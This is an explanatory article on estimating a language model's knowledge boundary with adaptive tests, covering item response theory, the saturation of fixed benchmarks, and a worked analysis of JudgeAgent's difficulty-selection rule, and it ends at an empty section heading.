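# Choosing question difficulty adaptively to estimate what a language model knows

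## What is a model's knowledge boundary, and what is an adaptive test?

An adaptive test chooses each question based on the answers so far. Psychologists have given such tests to people since 1905, and researchers now build them for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In these tests, a program called the evaluator questions the model being tested (the target model), grades its answers and sets the difficulty of the next question. The test is meant to locate the target's knowledge boundary, which is the division between questions the model can reliably answer and questions it cannot.

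In a medical test, the evaluator might first ask which virus is the main cause of hand, foot and mouth disease. If the target correctly answers "coxsackievirus", the evaluator asks a harder question, such as which of several descriptions of meiosis II, a stage of cell division, is right. If the target gets that right too, the evaluator describes a patient who has swallowed a toxic substance and a doctor who has begun treatment, and asks what kind of treatment is missing. If the target gets the virus wrong, the evaluator stays with simple recall questions. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives questions like these as samples of its easy, medium and hard levels. Its evaluator, also called JudgeAgent, sets the level from an average over several answers, so difficulty rises more slowly in a real run than in this example. The July 2026 version of the paper (Shi, Jiang and colleagues,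 2026) gives the reason for adapting: benchmarks, the standard question sets for comparing models, have fixed difficulties that often do not suit the model being tested.

### The knowledge boundary

Whether a model counts as knowing a fact depends on what "reliably" means, because the same fact can be worded in many ways and a model may respond correctly to one wording and wrongly to another. For example, a model might correctly complete the sentence "Hand, foot and mouth disease is usually caused by…" but fail when a user asks directly which virus usually causes it.

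Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, answer with a definition. Take a fact and every way of asking for it. Under each wording the model has some probability of producing the right answer. Fix a threshold somewhere above 0.5. The fact then falls into one of three classes:

- prompt-agnostic knowledge, if the probability clears the threshold under every wording (a prompt is the text a user gives the model);
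- unanswerable knowledge, if it falls short under every wording;
- prompt-sensitive knowledge, in all other cases.

Yin and colleagues count prompt-sensitive facts as inside the boundary. A single wording that works is enough.

The middle class is large, at least in older models. Yin and colleagues tested four of them on PARAREL, a set of facts with several hand-written wordings for each, and scored each model in three ways. First, they asked each question in one wording picked at random. Then they gave credit if any of the listed wordings produced the right answer. Finally, they searched for a better wording with an algorithm that adjusts the numerical form of the question to make the right answer more probable, penalises changes in meaning, and converts the result back into words.

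| Model | One random wording | Any listed wording | Searched wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2 (7B) | 34.43% | 54.78% | 71.36% |
| Vicuna (7B) | 34.19% | 54.97% | 69.63% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 23.23% | 40.78% | 55.95% |
| GPT-2 (774M) | 9.27% | 18.18% | 47.68% |

So LLaMA2 "knows" either a third of these facts or more than two thirds, depending on how hard the tester tries. GPT-2's score rises fivefold when the tester tries harder.

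The search algorithm works towards the correct answer, so it might produce the results in the last column by building that answer into the question. To check, Yin and colleagues ran the same search on false facts, which no model should be able to supply. On one such set, LLaMA2's success rate rose only slightly, from 1.32% with a random wording to 3.41% with a searched one. This is only partly reassuring, because the model may have learned the true statement that contradicts a false one, which could make the false one harder to elicit than a true statement the model never encountered. The four models also date from 2019 to 2023, so the size of the gap would need to be measured again for the models of 2026.

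Ten months later a survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), refined the scheme. Because no tester can try every wording of a question, the survey separates an outward boundary from a parametric one. The outward boundary encloses the facts a model gets right under all the wordings testers have tried. The parametric boundary encloses everything the model holds in its parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and could produce under at least one wording. A universal boundary encloses both, along with everything else humans know and can express as question and answer. The survey also divides Yin and colleagues' unanswerable class into facts that people know but this particular model doesn't, and facts that nobody knows, which a test graded against an answer key never covers.

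A correct answer therefore shows that a fact is inside the parametric boundary, unless it was a lucky guess, but wrong answers to even twenty wordings of a question don't show that the fact is outside, because another wording might work. The survey notes that most existing methods for finding a boundary look for the outward one. Adaptive tests like the one in the opening example do too. They use only one wording per question, so a wrong answer could mean either that the target model lacks the fact or that the wording was unlucky.

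Two papers define the boundary by what a tester can do, rather than by the theory of wordings. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, define it through two sets of questions, those a model can answer confidently and accurately and those it cannot. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, look for questions a model passes about half the time when its answers vary at random between attempts. As *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) notes, the knowledge boundary began as an informal notion of missing facts and has become a property that researchers measure and that depends on the prompting.

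The definitions disagree about facts near the boundary. Suppose a model gets a fact right half the time under every wording. Wang and colleagues place questions about that fact on the boundary and consider them the most informative to ask. Yin and colleagues, whose threshold is above 0.5, classify the fact as unanswerable. A person who has to rely on the answer would probably prefer Yin and colleagues' definition, but questions at the half-way point are more useful to a test designer, for a reason that comes from the theory of testing people.

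### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychometricians, who study mental measurement, describe a test-taker by one number, ability, and a question by another, difficulty. Item response theory is the family of statistical models that turn these numbers into the chance of a correct answer. Weiss, in *Introduction to CAT*, names as one of its major advantages that people and questions share a scale, so that a tester can compare one with the other directly. The simplest member of the family, the Rasch model, needs only the gap between the two numbers:

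P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

Take a target model with an ability of 1.

- On a question of difficulty 1 the gap is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of a correct answer is 1/2.
- On an easier question, of difficulty -1, the gap is 2, exp(-2) is about 0.14, and the chance is 0.88.
- On a harder one, of difficulty 2, the gap is -1, exp(1) is about 2.72, and the chance drops to 0.27.

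Only the gap between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change nothing. The zero point is a convention, and testers usually set it at the average test-taker's ability.

Solving the formula for difficulty gives the level at which a model reaches any chosen success rate. The success rate is 50% where difficulty equals ability, and Wang and colleagues look for their boundary there. If "reliably" means nine times in ten, the boundary is lower by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2 units. At the same distance above the 50% point, the model still gets one question in ten right. Under this formula, the success rate falls gradually from 90% to 10% over about 4.4 units, and the location of the knowledge boundary within that range depends on the chosen threshold.

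Testers estimate each question's difficulty by giving the questions to many test-takers and analyzing the pattern of right and wrong answers, a process called calibration.

The Rasch model ignores guessing and differences in how sharply questions separate strong test-takers from weak ones. Its formula lets the chance of a correct answer fall towards zero, although blind guessing on a four-option multiple-choice question succeeds a quarter of the time. Larger models in the same family add a term for each of these factors. More fundamentally, all of these models, in their usual form, give a test-taker a single ability. A language model that is strong in cardiology and weak in toxicology gets one number somewhere in between, which is much less detailed than the fact-by-fact boundary of Yin and colleagues.

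### From one question at a time to blocks of questions

The first adaptive test was Alfred Binet's intelligence test for children, which he and Théodore Simon published in 1905. As Weiss describes it, Binet assigned a question to an age level when about half the children of that age could answer it. The examiner started at the level that seemed right for the child, gave a set of questions, scored them on the spot, and moved up or down a level according to the result. The test ended once the examiner found a level where the child got everything right and another where the child got everything wrong.

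Mass testing then pushed the idea aside. Killcross (1976), in *A Review of Research in Tailored Testing*, a report for the British Army, traces the change to the two world wars. Armies needed to test large groups with pencil and paper, and that meant the same questions for all. Psychologists came to treat uniformity as a mark of rigour. Killcross points out that one form of assessment had always adapted to the individual, namely the interview. (Shi and colleagues call their own approach "Agent-as-Interviewer".)

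The idea returned through information theory. According to Killcross, Hick proposed in 1950 that an intelligence test should branch. Half the population should be able to answer the first question, half of those who passed it should be able to answer the next, and so on. Frederic Lord coined the term "tailored testing" at a conference in 1968. Five years later, Weiss proposed a computer-run version of Binet's test that moved up one level of difficulty after a correct answer and down one level after a wrong one.

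Modern computerised adaptive tests replace the levels with the continuous scale of item response theory. The computer starts with a guess at the person's ability and picks the most informative question for that ability, as measured by Fisher information, from a bank of calibrated questions. It scores the answer, revises the estimate and picks again. In Weiss's worked example, the estimate starts at 0, falls to -1 after a wrong answer and rises to -0.5 after a correct one, with the steps shrinking as answers accumulate. The test stops when the margin of error is small enough for its purpose. People of any ability typically get about half the answers correct, because the computer keeps choosing questions they have about a 50% chance of answering correctly.

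The main benefit of adaptive tests is that they are shorter. Weiss and Şahin (2024), in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, report that adaptive testing has cut test length by at least 50% with no loss of precision in many studies over half a century. In their most striking example, an adaptive version of a 616-item psychiatric questionnaire used 30 items on average and took 22 minutes instead of 115. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those from the full questionnaire. Few tests are that long to begin with, so a 95% reduction in items is unlikely elsewhere.

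Multistage tests adapt more coarsely, scoring a block of questions before routing the person to an easier or harder block. Boğaziçi University's *Practical Applications Adaptive Testing* lists two well-known examples. PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, adopted the design for reading in 2018 and for mathematics in 2022. The SAT, the American college-admission test, has used it since 2023, with two blocks per section. Binet's original procedure also moved by sets of questions, so it is arguably closer to multistage tests than to the one-question-at-a-time tests usually said to descend from it.

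The three-level rule for language models resembles a multistage test. JudgeAgent first asks a small batch of stored questions, three in the main experiments of the 2025 version, and uses their combined score to route the target to easy, medium or hard questions. It uses only these broad levels and does not estimate ability on a continuous scale. The resemblance weakens after the first batch, because JudgeAgent reconsiders the level after each new question. Also, designers of a multistage test know from calibration how hard each block is, whereas JudgeAgent asks a language model to write a question at the chosen level.

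### Selecting, rewriting and generating questions

"Dynamic" or "adaptive" evaluation of language models can mean three separate operations, which researchers often conflate. Shi and colleagues (2025), for example, cite two earlier systems in their introduction as modifying benchmark questions, but in their review of related work they describe the same two as generating questions, one from Google Trends categories and the other from current events.

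Selecting means asking a stored question unchanged, as all the tests for people above do. *AutoJudger* (Ding, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that handle images as well as text. It uses an agent, a program that a language model steers, to test them on fewer questions from existing benchmarks. A stored question can have a calibrated difficulty because other test-takers have already answered it. But the question may also have been in the target's training data, a problem called contamination, and then a correct answer may show only that the model has seen it before.

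An evaluator can reword a question while still testing the same fact. This offers some protection against memorised questions, and Yin and colleagues also use it to probe for prompt-sensitive knowledge. But their results show how much wording alone can affect a model's answers, so a difficulty calibrated on the old version may not hold for the new one.

Generating produces a new question, often about a different fact. JudgeAgent first asks stored questions, called seed questions, and then generates new ones from related reference texts. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) describes a scheme in which one agent writes a problem, another checks that it is valid, and a third tries to solve it. Generation provides a practically unlimited supply of questions that the target cannot have memorised word for word. However, nobody has answered these questions before, so no calibration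 is available for them.

Some systems both select existing questions and generate new ones. Wang and colleagues start from a calibrated bank and add new questions only when a target falls outside the bank's range. JudgeAgent selects its seed questions and generates the rest. The label "hard" on a generated question is the level the evaluator requested, and the question's actual difficulty for a given target can be measured only from answers.

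## Why can a test of fixed difficulty not map everything a model knows?

Suppose a small language model correctly answers two of 100 questions written for specialists. The tester knows that the model is no specialist, but not whether it knows school biology. Shi and colleagues use this kind of case to argue for JudgeAgent in the 2025 version of their paper. They write that a test of fixed difficulty can identify models that do badly, but if the questions are far too hard for a model, its score doesn't show how far its knowledge reaches.

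The same problem arises in reverse when a strong model takes an easy test. The model gets nearly everything right, and the tester can't tell whether its knowledge ends just above the level of the test or far above it. Psychometricians call the crowding of scores at the bottom of the range a floor effect and at the top a ceiling effect.

A test that is too hard can fail to distinguish between weaker models. Suppose three language models with abilities of 0, -1 and -2 take a test of 100 questions, all of difficulty 4. Under the Rasch model, they would average 1.8, 0.7 and 0.2 correct answers, and each of the two weaker models would more likely than not score zero. A score of zero sets an upper limit on a model's ability but no lower limit. If the questions had difficulty 0, the same models would average about 50, 27 and 12 correct answers.

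Recent tests have been too hard for some models and too easy for others. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, reports a very hard test on which GPT-5.2 came first with 11.6%, Claude Opus 4.5 got 4.6%, and several models solved nothing, so the test can't rank those models against each other. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The top five models all scored between 96% and 98% on a single try.

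Kelly and colleagues did separate those five models by grouping the prompts into families of four related ones and counting a family only if the model succeeded consistently across the variants and across repeated tries. The five then scored between 80.5% and 92.4%. So an easy test can still be useful for a strong model, but it then measures reliability on simple tasks and doesn't show the upper limit of the model's knowledge.

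### How much one answer reveals

Fisher information measures how much a single answer narrows the estimate of ability. For a question with only right and wrong answers, it is

information = (slope)² / (P(1 - P))

where P is the chance of a correct answer and the slope is the rate at which P rises with ability. A steep slope helps because models of slightly different ability then get noticeably different results. The denominator is the variance of the answer, or how much it varies by luck.

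Differentiating the Rasch formula gives a slope of p(1 - p), where p is the Rasch chance of success. Squaring that and dividing by p(1 - p) leaves

information = p(1 - p)

Under the Rasch model, the information a question gives about ability is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is largest, at 0.25, when difficulty equals ability and p is 1/2. It falls to about 0.105 when difficulty and ability differ by 2 units, and to about 0.018, one fourteenth of the maximum, when they differ by 4. A test that is too easy is exactly as uninformative as one that is too hard by the same amount.

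Information from separate answers adds up, so after n questions at the same gap, the standard error of the ability estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the truth) is 1 / √(n × p(1 - p)). Reaching a standard error of 0.3 therefore takes about 11.1 / (p(1 - p)) questions, which is 45 at the right difficulty, 106 at a gap of 2 and 630 at a gap of 4. These figures are approximate, especially the last, because at a gap of 4 the estimate depends on about eleven unusual answers out of 630.

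Guessing breaks the symmetry. If a model picks blindly among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its overall chance of being right is P = 1/4 + 3/4 × p, where p is the chance that it knows the answer. The general formula then gives quite different numbers.

| Questions, compared with the model's ability | Information without guessing | Questions needed without guessing | Questions needed with four options and blind guessing |
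| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 units too easy | 0.018 | 630 | 843 |
| 2 units too easy | 0.105 | 106 | 146 |
| Matched | 0.25 | 45 | 75 |
| 2 units too hard | 0.105 | 106 | 402 |
| 4 units too hard | 0.018 | 630 | about 12,300 |

When a multiple-choice test is much too hard for a model, nearly all of its correct answers are lucky guesses, and it takes thousands of questions to find the few that aren't. This makes Shi and colleagues' example of a weak model on a hard test the more serious of the two cases, at least for multiple choice.

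Some benchmark questions do not distinguish between the models that take them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. The models dated from 2023 to 2026 and ranged from a very small one, with 0.8 billion parameters, to the strongest available. Yet on 1,685 questions (8%), every text-generating model gave the same answer, usually the correct one, and Land and Bikel dropped those questions before fitting their item response model. The share would be at least as high for any smaller group of these models, because the group would also agree on those questions.

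Errors in the answer key can also distort scores near the ceiling. Land and Bikel looked for questions that more able models are more likely to get "wrong". According to a check that used several strong models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions were mislabelled. When a model scores 97% on a benchmark with errors like these, it may have answered some of the missing 3% correctly.

### Spreading a fixed test over many difficulties

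The best objection is that a fixed test doesn't need to have a single difficulty. A tester can give every model the same set of questions, with some easy, some hard and many in between, so that both weak and strong models get questions at their level.

The Rasch model lets us calculate how many questions a test needs to measure a range of abilities with equal precision. Each question provides p(1 - p) of information, where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is also the slope of the success curve, which rises from 0 to 1, so the area under p(1 - p) is exactly 1. If a test has k questions per unit of difficulty, its total information is therefore k for any language model whose ability is well inside the test's range. A standard error of 0.3 requires a total of 11.1, or about 11 questions per unit of difficulty.

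Suppose the models to be tested have abilities between -4 and 4. At 11 questions per unit of ability, the test needs roughly 90 questions to cover that range. But a model with an ability of 4 has questions below its level and none above it, so the test gives only half as much information about it as about a model in the middle of the range, and the standard error of its estimate is 0.42. The tester can reduce this error by extending the questions past both ends of the range. With a margin of 2 units on each side, the test has about 133 questions and the standard error at the ends is 0.32. With 3 units, it has about 155 questions and the error is 0.31.

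Arranging the difficulties differently can't do much better. Each question provides a total of 1 unit of information across the whole ability scale, and a standard error of 0.3 requires 11.1 per unit of ability. A fixed test therefore needs at least 89 questions to reach that standard error over the full range of 8 units.

An ideal adaptive test, which asks every question at exactly the model's level, needs 45 questions. A real one needs somewhat more because the evaluator doesn't know that level at the start. Adapting saves between a half and two thirds of the questions in a fixed test. The saving grows when the models differ more, because each additional unit of range adds 11 questions to the fixed test and very few to the adaptive one.

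Shi and colleagues are right about fixed difficulty, but their argument doesn't extend to every fixed set of questions. About 155 questions, well spaced in difficulty, would place any model in the range almost as precisely as an adaptive test does. The fixed test is less efficient, but that matters less for language models than for people. A hundred extra questions might take a person a couple of hours and a good deal of concentration, while a language model doesn't get tired and a tester can send it all the questions at once.

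Asking fewer questions matters again when the tester wants a separate result for each subject. Placing a model in 50 medical specialties would take about 7,750 questions with a spread test and 2,250 with an ideal adaptive test. It also matters when each question takes a lot of time or compute, such as a task that takes an agent hours. A spread test also works only if the tester knows how hard the questions are, because a benchmark assembled without that knowledge may have most of its questions in a narrow band of difficulty.

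### How fast fixed tests go out of date

A more damaging problem for the spread test is that models improve until even its hardest questions are too easy for them. Contamination also makes individual questions easy for any model that has memorised them, however hard they are for other models. A test that covered difficulties from -4 to 4 when it came out may later have almost no questions hard enough for the newest models.

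For years, models have been taking less time to reach high scores on new benchmarks. Shi and colleagues note that no model reached 80% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark from 2020, until 2023, whereas models reached 80% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, within about a year. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists scores of 35% for Claude 2 (July 2023), 49% for a version of GPT-4o (August 2024) and 87% for Grok 4 (July 2025).

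By April 2026, GPQA Diamond could no longer reliably separate the top models. There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* page lists six models, released between December 2025 and April 2026, with scores from 93.2% to 94.4%. According to CodeSOTA, another site that collects benchmark results, the test has only 198 questions, and specialists with doctorates get about 65% in their own field. The gap between first and sixth place is 1.2 percentage points, or two or three questions, which is less than the standard error of about 1.7 points for a score of 94% on a test this size.

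*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into a measure of saturation, the state in which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Its saturation index is exp(-R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. For the top five GPQA Diamond scores above, the index is about 0.99.

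Of the 60 text benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which they class as high or very high saturation. That count depends heavily on how they calculate the standard error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so GPQA Diamond counts as a test of 14. Using the real numbers would lower every index (to about 0.89 for GPQA Diamond), and more than four-fifths of the benchmarks would move to a different one of the five saturation classes. The order of the benchmarks would hardly change, so the ranking is more reliable than the count of 29.

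The same data gave little support to several common explanations of saturation. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple choice. Private test sets did no better than public ones, though only four of the 60 were private, too few to settle the matter. The share of saturated benchmarks rose with age, from 42.9% for those less than two years old to 54.5% for those over five, but that difference could easily be chance. Larger test sets were less saturated. This follows partly from how the index is defined, since more questions mean a smaller standard error, but the information formula also predicts it, because a tester can make up for uninformative questions by asking more of them.

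The index can be high whether scores cluster near the floor or the ceiling, so it would also be high if the five best models all scored about 5%. Akhtar and colleagues call that low-score case stagnation, and point out that such a benchmark may become useful again when better models arrive. A benchmark at its ceiling can't recover this way, because better models would also score near the top.

Other knowledge tests leave models different amounts of room to improve. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* reports, citing Stanford researchers, that the leading models score over 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Claude Fable 5 has the best score, 55.5%, in the testing company Artificial Analysis' own runs of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions that its makers designed to be difficult for AI. Although that score is well short of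 the ceiling, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy evaluation, along with GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the original Humanity's Last Exam with a refined 1,000-question version. It also revised AA-Omniscience, its own knowledge test, by removing saturated questions and those it had made public, adding new ones, and correcting those that were ambiguous or wrong. Removing saturated questions is a slow form of adaptation, in which people adjust the difficulty to suit the leading models once every few months instead of after every answer. The revised test has fewer questions at a small model's level than before, so each revision of this kind makes the floor effect worse.

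*RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), from Epoch AI's newsletter, describes GPQA as clearly saturated and recommends that new benchmarks give up at least one of four features: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and tasks that human experts do better than AI. This is a problem for adaptive tests too. JudgeAgent asks short text questions that a program can grade, so it can measure a strong model only up to the hardest question of that kind its evaluator can write.

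### Thirty months of new questions

If contamination were the main reason fixed tests age, a tester could solve the problem by drawing new questions from a secret bank each time, without adapting the difficulty. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *LLMEval-Fair*. They collected 78,009 exam questions from Chinese universities and used a language model to expand them to over 220,000, for example by turning a multiple-choice question into several fill-in-the-blank ones. From June 2023 to December 2025 they tested nearly 60 models. For each evaluation, a program randomly drew 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten disciplines, regardless of how the model was doing. GPT-4o graded every answer from 0 to 3, and the researchers converted the total to a score out of 100.

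The scores rose and then flattened at around 90. Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored highest at 93.67, followed by DeepSeek-R1 at 91.23, while GPT-5 scored 87.90 and GPT-4o 82.51. The questions were meant to be new to the models, so leaked answers are an unlikely cause of the plateau.

The test's fixed difficulty explains much of the flattening in scores, though Zhang and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit of current model architectures on knowledge-heavy tasks. The exam questions stayed at about the same level for 30 months, and on a test of fixed difficulty equal gains in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in score. Under the Rasch formula, one more unit of ability raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%. The curve would therefore flatten even if the models kept improving at the same pace. Fixed difficulty doesn't explain why the curve flattens near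 90 instead of 100. Gaps in the models' knowledge probably contribute to that, since the researchers sorted a sample of wrong answers from all the models by hand and attributed 47.7% to gaps in subject knowledge. The models were weakest in literature, medicine and military studies.

Despite the plateau, the models ranked in the same order each time Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with fresh samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 questions. One reason follows from the information formula. At a success rate of 90%, a right-or-wrong question carries 0.09 units of information, so 1,000 of them give a standard error of about 0.1. About 360 questions at the ideal difficulty would give the same precision. Random sampling from a big enough bank is therefore a workable alternative to adapting, as long as the tester can ask nearly three times as many questions and the models' success rates haven't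 risen much above 90%.

The effect of keeping the questions secret is harder to determine. To test for memorisation, the researchers asked six models to fill in missing parts of 1,000 questions from their own bank and from public benchmarks. On average, the models completed 82 items from the private bank, compared with 124 from the Chinese part of AGIEval and 109 from C-Eval, two public collections of exam questions. This is consistent with some leakage of the public sets. But the average for the English part of AGIEval was only 85, and o3-mini completed more items from the private bank (75) than from any of the public sets. Models can evidently infer a fair number of the missing parts without having seen the questions before.

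Zhang and colleagues have published the entire question bank so that others can reproduce their results. Developers can therefore train future models on it, which ends any protection the secrecy gave.

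## How does an evaluator turn running scores into the next difficulty level?

JudgeAgent chooses the next difficulty level by comparing the model's average score with two thresholds. Correct answers earn points, with more for harder questions. The numbers below come from the 2025 version of the paper by Shi and colleagues. In the abstract of the July 2026 version, they still describe the test as an interview over several turns that adapts in difficulty.

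### The rule, step by step

JudgeAgent divides a benchmark into batches of three seed questions and scores each batch as a separate test, starting from zero.

1. The target model answers the three seed questions. A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is labelled easy, 1.5 if it is labelled medium or has no label, and 2 if it is labelled hard. A wrong answer earns nothing.
2. JudgeAgent divides the points by the number of questions asked so far. The result is the running score.
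3. If the running score is at most 0.5, the next question will be easy. If it is above 0.5 but at most 1, the next question will be medium. Above 1, it will be hard.
4. JudgeAgent writes one new question at that level, asks it, grades the answer and updates the running score.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has asked three new questions, and then starts the next batch.

Suppose the target gets two of three unlabelled seed questions right and earns 3 points. Its running score is 3/3, or 1, so the first new question is medium. A correct answer raises the score to 4.5/4, or 1.125, so the next question is hard. The target misses it, so the score falls to 4.5/5, or 0.9, and the last question is medium again.

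After the last batch, JudgeAgent divides the total points by the total number of questions to get an overall score. Shi and colleagues used MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, which makes 424 full batches with one question left over. But each choice of difficulty is based on three to five answers.

Shi and colleagues chose three seed questions per batch and three rounds by looking at how much JudgeAgent's advice helped the target. JudgeAgent writes this advice at the end of each batch, and the target then tries the seed questions again. For GPT-4.1 on MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions about news articles, the first round added 2.04 percentage points to accuracy and the last one they tried added 0.23. Larger batches saved time but made the advice worse, and with nine seeds per batch it did more harm than good. We can't tell from either result whether three seeds are enough to pick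 the right difficulty level.

### Where the points and thresholds come from

In an appendix, Shi and colleagues derive the numbers from four rules that they think any reasonable scheme should satisfy:

- Balance: harder questions earn more, and equal numbers of correct easy and hard answers are worth the same as that total number of correct medium answers. The three levels also get equal shares of the usual range of the average.
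- Generalizability: the same points and thresholds work for questions without difficulty labels.
- Improvability: a correct answer raises the average, and it must be possible to reach the next level.
- Stability: the longer a model has stayed at a level, the harder it is to move up.

A correct answer earns c1 points on an easy question, c2 on a medium one and c3 on a hard one. Balance requires c1 + c3 = 2 × c2. A correct answer to an unlabelled question earns c2, so the average score on unlabelled questions ranges from 0, if every answer is wrong, to c2, if every answer is right. Dividing that range into three equal parts puts the thresholds at c2/3 and 2 × c2/3. By generalizability, the same thresholds apply to labelled questions.

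Improvability requires a correct answer to be worth more than the threshold above it, since otherwise no run of correct answers could lift the average past that threshold. So c1 must exceed c2/3. (The matching condition for medium questions, that c2 exceeds 2 × c2/3, always holds.)

Stability turns out to add nothing. Take a model with an average of a after N questions, below a threshold t, at a level where each correct answer earns c. To get past the threshold it needs n correct answers in a row, where

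n > (t - a) × N / (c - t)

Whenever c is greater than t, n grows with N, so any scheme that satisfies improvability also satisfies stability. Shi and colleagues prove the converse.

They then set c2 to 1.5, which makes the thresholds 0.5 and 1. c1 can then be anything between 0.5 and 1.5. They choose 1 "for convenience", and balance makes c3 equal to 2.

This derivation does not use any model's answers. The value of 1.5 is only a choice of unit, because doubling all the points and both thresholds would not change any decision. The thresholds correspond to answering one third and two thirds of unlabelled questions correctly, and they are thirds because there are three levels. The designer of a calibrated test would instead calculate the accuracy at which a harder question starts to give more information than a medium one. That accuracy depends on how much harder the question is, which the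 derivation does not include.

The symmetry also disappears once the test is under way. Hard questions earn 2 points, so the average can rise above 1.5, towards 2. The range for hard questions is then 1 to 2, twice as wide as each of the other two.

### Every path through a batch

The table lists the possibilities for three seeds and three rounds, assuming the seeds are unlabelled, as in MedQA and MultiHop-RAG. Shi and colleagues don't list these possibilities, but they can be calculated from the rule.

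| Seeds right | Score after seeds | First new question | Second new question | Third new question | Possible final scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Easy | Easy | Easy | 0 to 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | Easy | Medium if the first was right, otherwise easy | Medium if both were right, otherwise easy | 0.25 to 0.92 |
| 2 | 1 | Medium | Hard if the first was right, otherwise medium | Hard if both were right, otherwise medium | 0.5 to 1.42 |
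| 3 | 1.5 | Hard | Hard | Medium if both were wrong, otherwise hard | 0.75 to 1.75 |

The model's answers to the three seed questions largely determine how hard the new questions are. A model that misses all three seeds gets three easy questions, however well it does on them. With one seed right, it never gets a hard question, and with two right, it never gets an easy one. With all three right, its first two questions are hard, and the third can be easier only if it misses both. No batch includes both an easy and a hard new question, so JudgeAgent never tests the full range of difficulty around any one set of seeds.

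More rounds would ease this constraint slowly. After missing all three seeds, a model would need four correct easy answers to reach the medium level and then seven correct medium answers to reach the hard one. With no further mistakes, it would get its first hard question in round 12.

With nine unlabelled seed questions and three rounds of one new question each, the difficulty level can change during the rounds only if the target model got exactly three, six or seven seeds right. For the other seven possible scores, the seeds alone determine the level of all three new questions. Larger batches would make the level depend more on the answers to new questions.

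The convenient choice of 1 point for an easy answer hardly matters here. Any value above 0.5 and up to 1, with the hard score adjusted to match, produces the same paths in a test of this length and changes only the final scores. Values just above 1 change some paths. For example, a model that answered one seed question correctly and then one of two new questions correctly would get a medium question at the end instead of an easy one.

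If the seeds are labelled by difficulty and all three are easy, three correct answers give an average of exactly 1, so the first new question is only medium. If all three are hard, two correct answers are enough to start at the hard level. Shi and colleagues use labelled seeds with QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and base the labels on how often people answered each question correctly. They describe "easy" questions as those that fewer than a third of people got right. This is probably a slip, because all the target models did best on the questions labelled easy.

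### How often a batch starts at each level

A target's accuracy on the seeds determines how often its batches start easy, medium or hard. If p is the chance of getting a seed right and the answers are independent, a batch starts hard with probability p³, medium with probability 3p²(1 - p), and easy otherwise. The table shows these probabilities for the seed accuracies that Shi and colleagues report for three of their targets.

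| Target and benchmark | Seed accuracy | Starts easy | Starts medium | Starts hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM4-Flash, MedQA | 80.09% | 10% | 38% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1, MedQA | 84.97% | 6% | 33% | 61% |
| Qwen3, MedQA | 91.71% | 2% | 21% | 77% |
| GLM4-Flash, MultiHop-RAG | 51.25% | 48% | 38% | 13% |
| Qwen3, MultiHop-RAG | 63.65% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-4.1, MultiHop-RAG | 68.94% | 23% | 44% | 33% |

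If JudgeAgent forms batches at random, these shares should be close to the real ones. If the benchmark groups similar questions together, a model's mistakes would cluster, so the model would get all seeds right or all wrong in more batches.

GLM4-Flash starts at all three levels on the same medical exam, and with random batches the differences are due to chance. At an accuracy of 80%, the average from three seeds has a standard error of about 0.35 points, and the medium range is only 0.5 points wide. The starting level is therefore a poor guide to the model's general ability and makes more sense as a response to the particular seeds. JudgeAgent looks for knowledge gaps near the questions a model missed, and a few simple questions about related material are a sensible way to find them.

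The treatment of ties strongly affects the starting difficulty. Three unlabelled seeds can produce only four averages (0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5), and two of these fall exactly on a threshold. JudgeAgent assigns them to the lower level. If it assigned them to the higher one, two correct seeds would be enough to start with a hard question, and GLM4-Flash would do so in 90% of its MedQA batches instead of 51%. The four design rules give no reason to prefer either choice.

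Contaminated seeds also raise the starting level. Shi and colleagues trained Llama3-8B-Instruct on the MultiHop-RAG questions themselves. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 48.77% to 88.45%, but its accuracy on the first new question rose only from 28.30% to 29.59%. By the formula above, the share of batches starting hard would rise from 12% to 69%, even though the model barely improved on new questions. The memorised answers stay in the running score for the rest of the batch, so after three correct seeds JudgeAgent asks at least two hard questions before it can lower the level.

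### What happens in a long run

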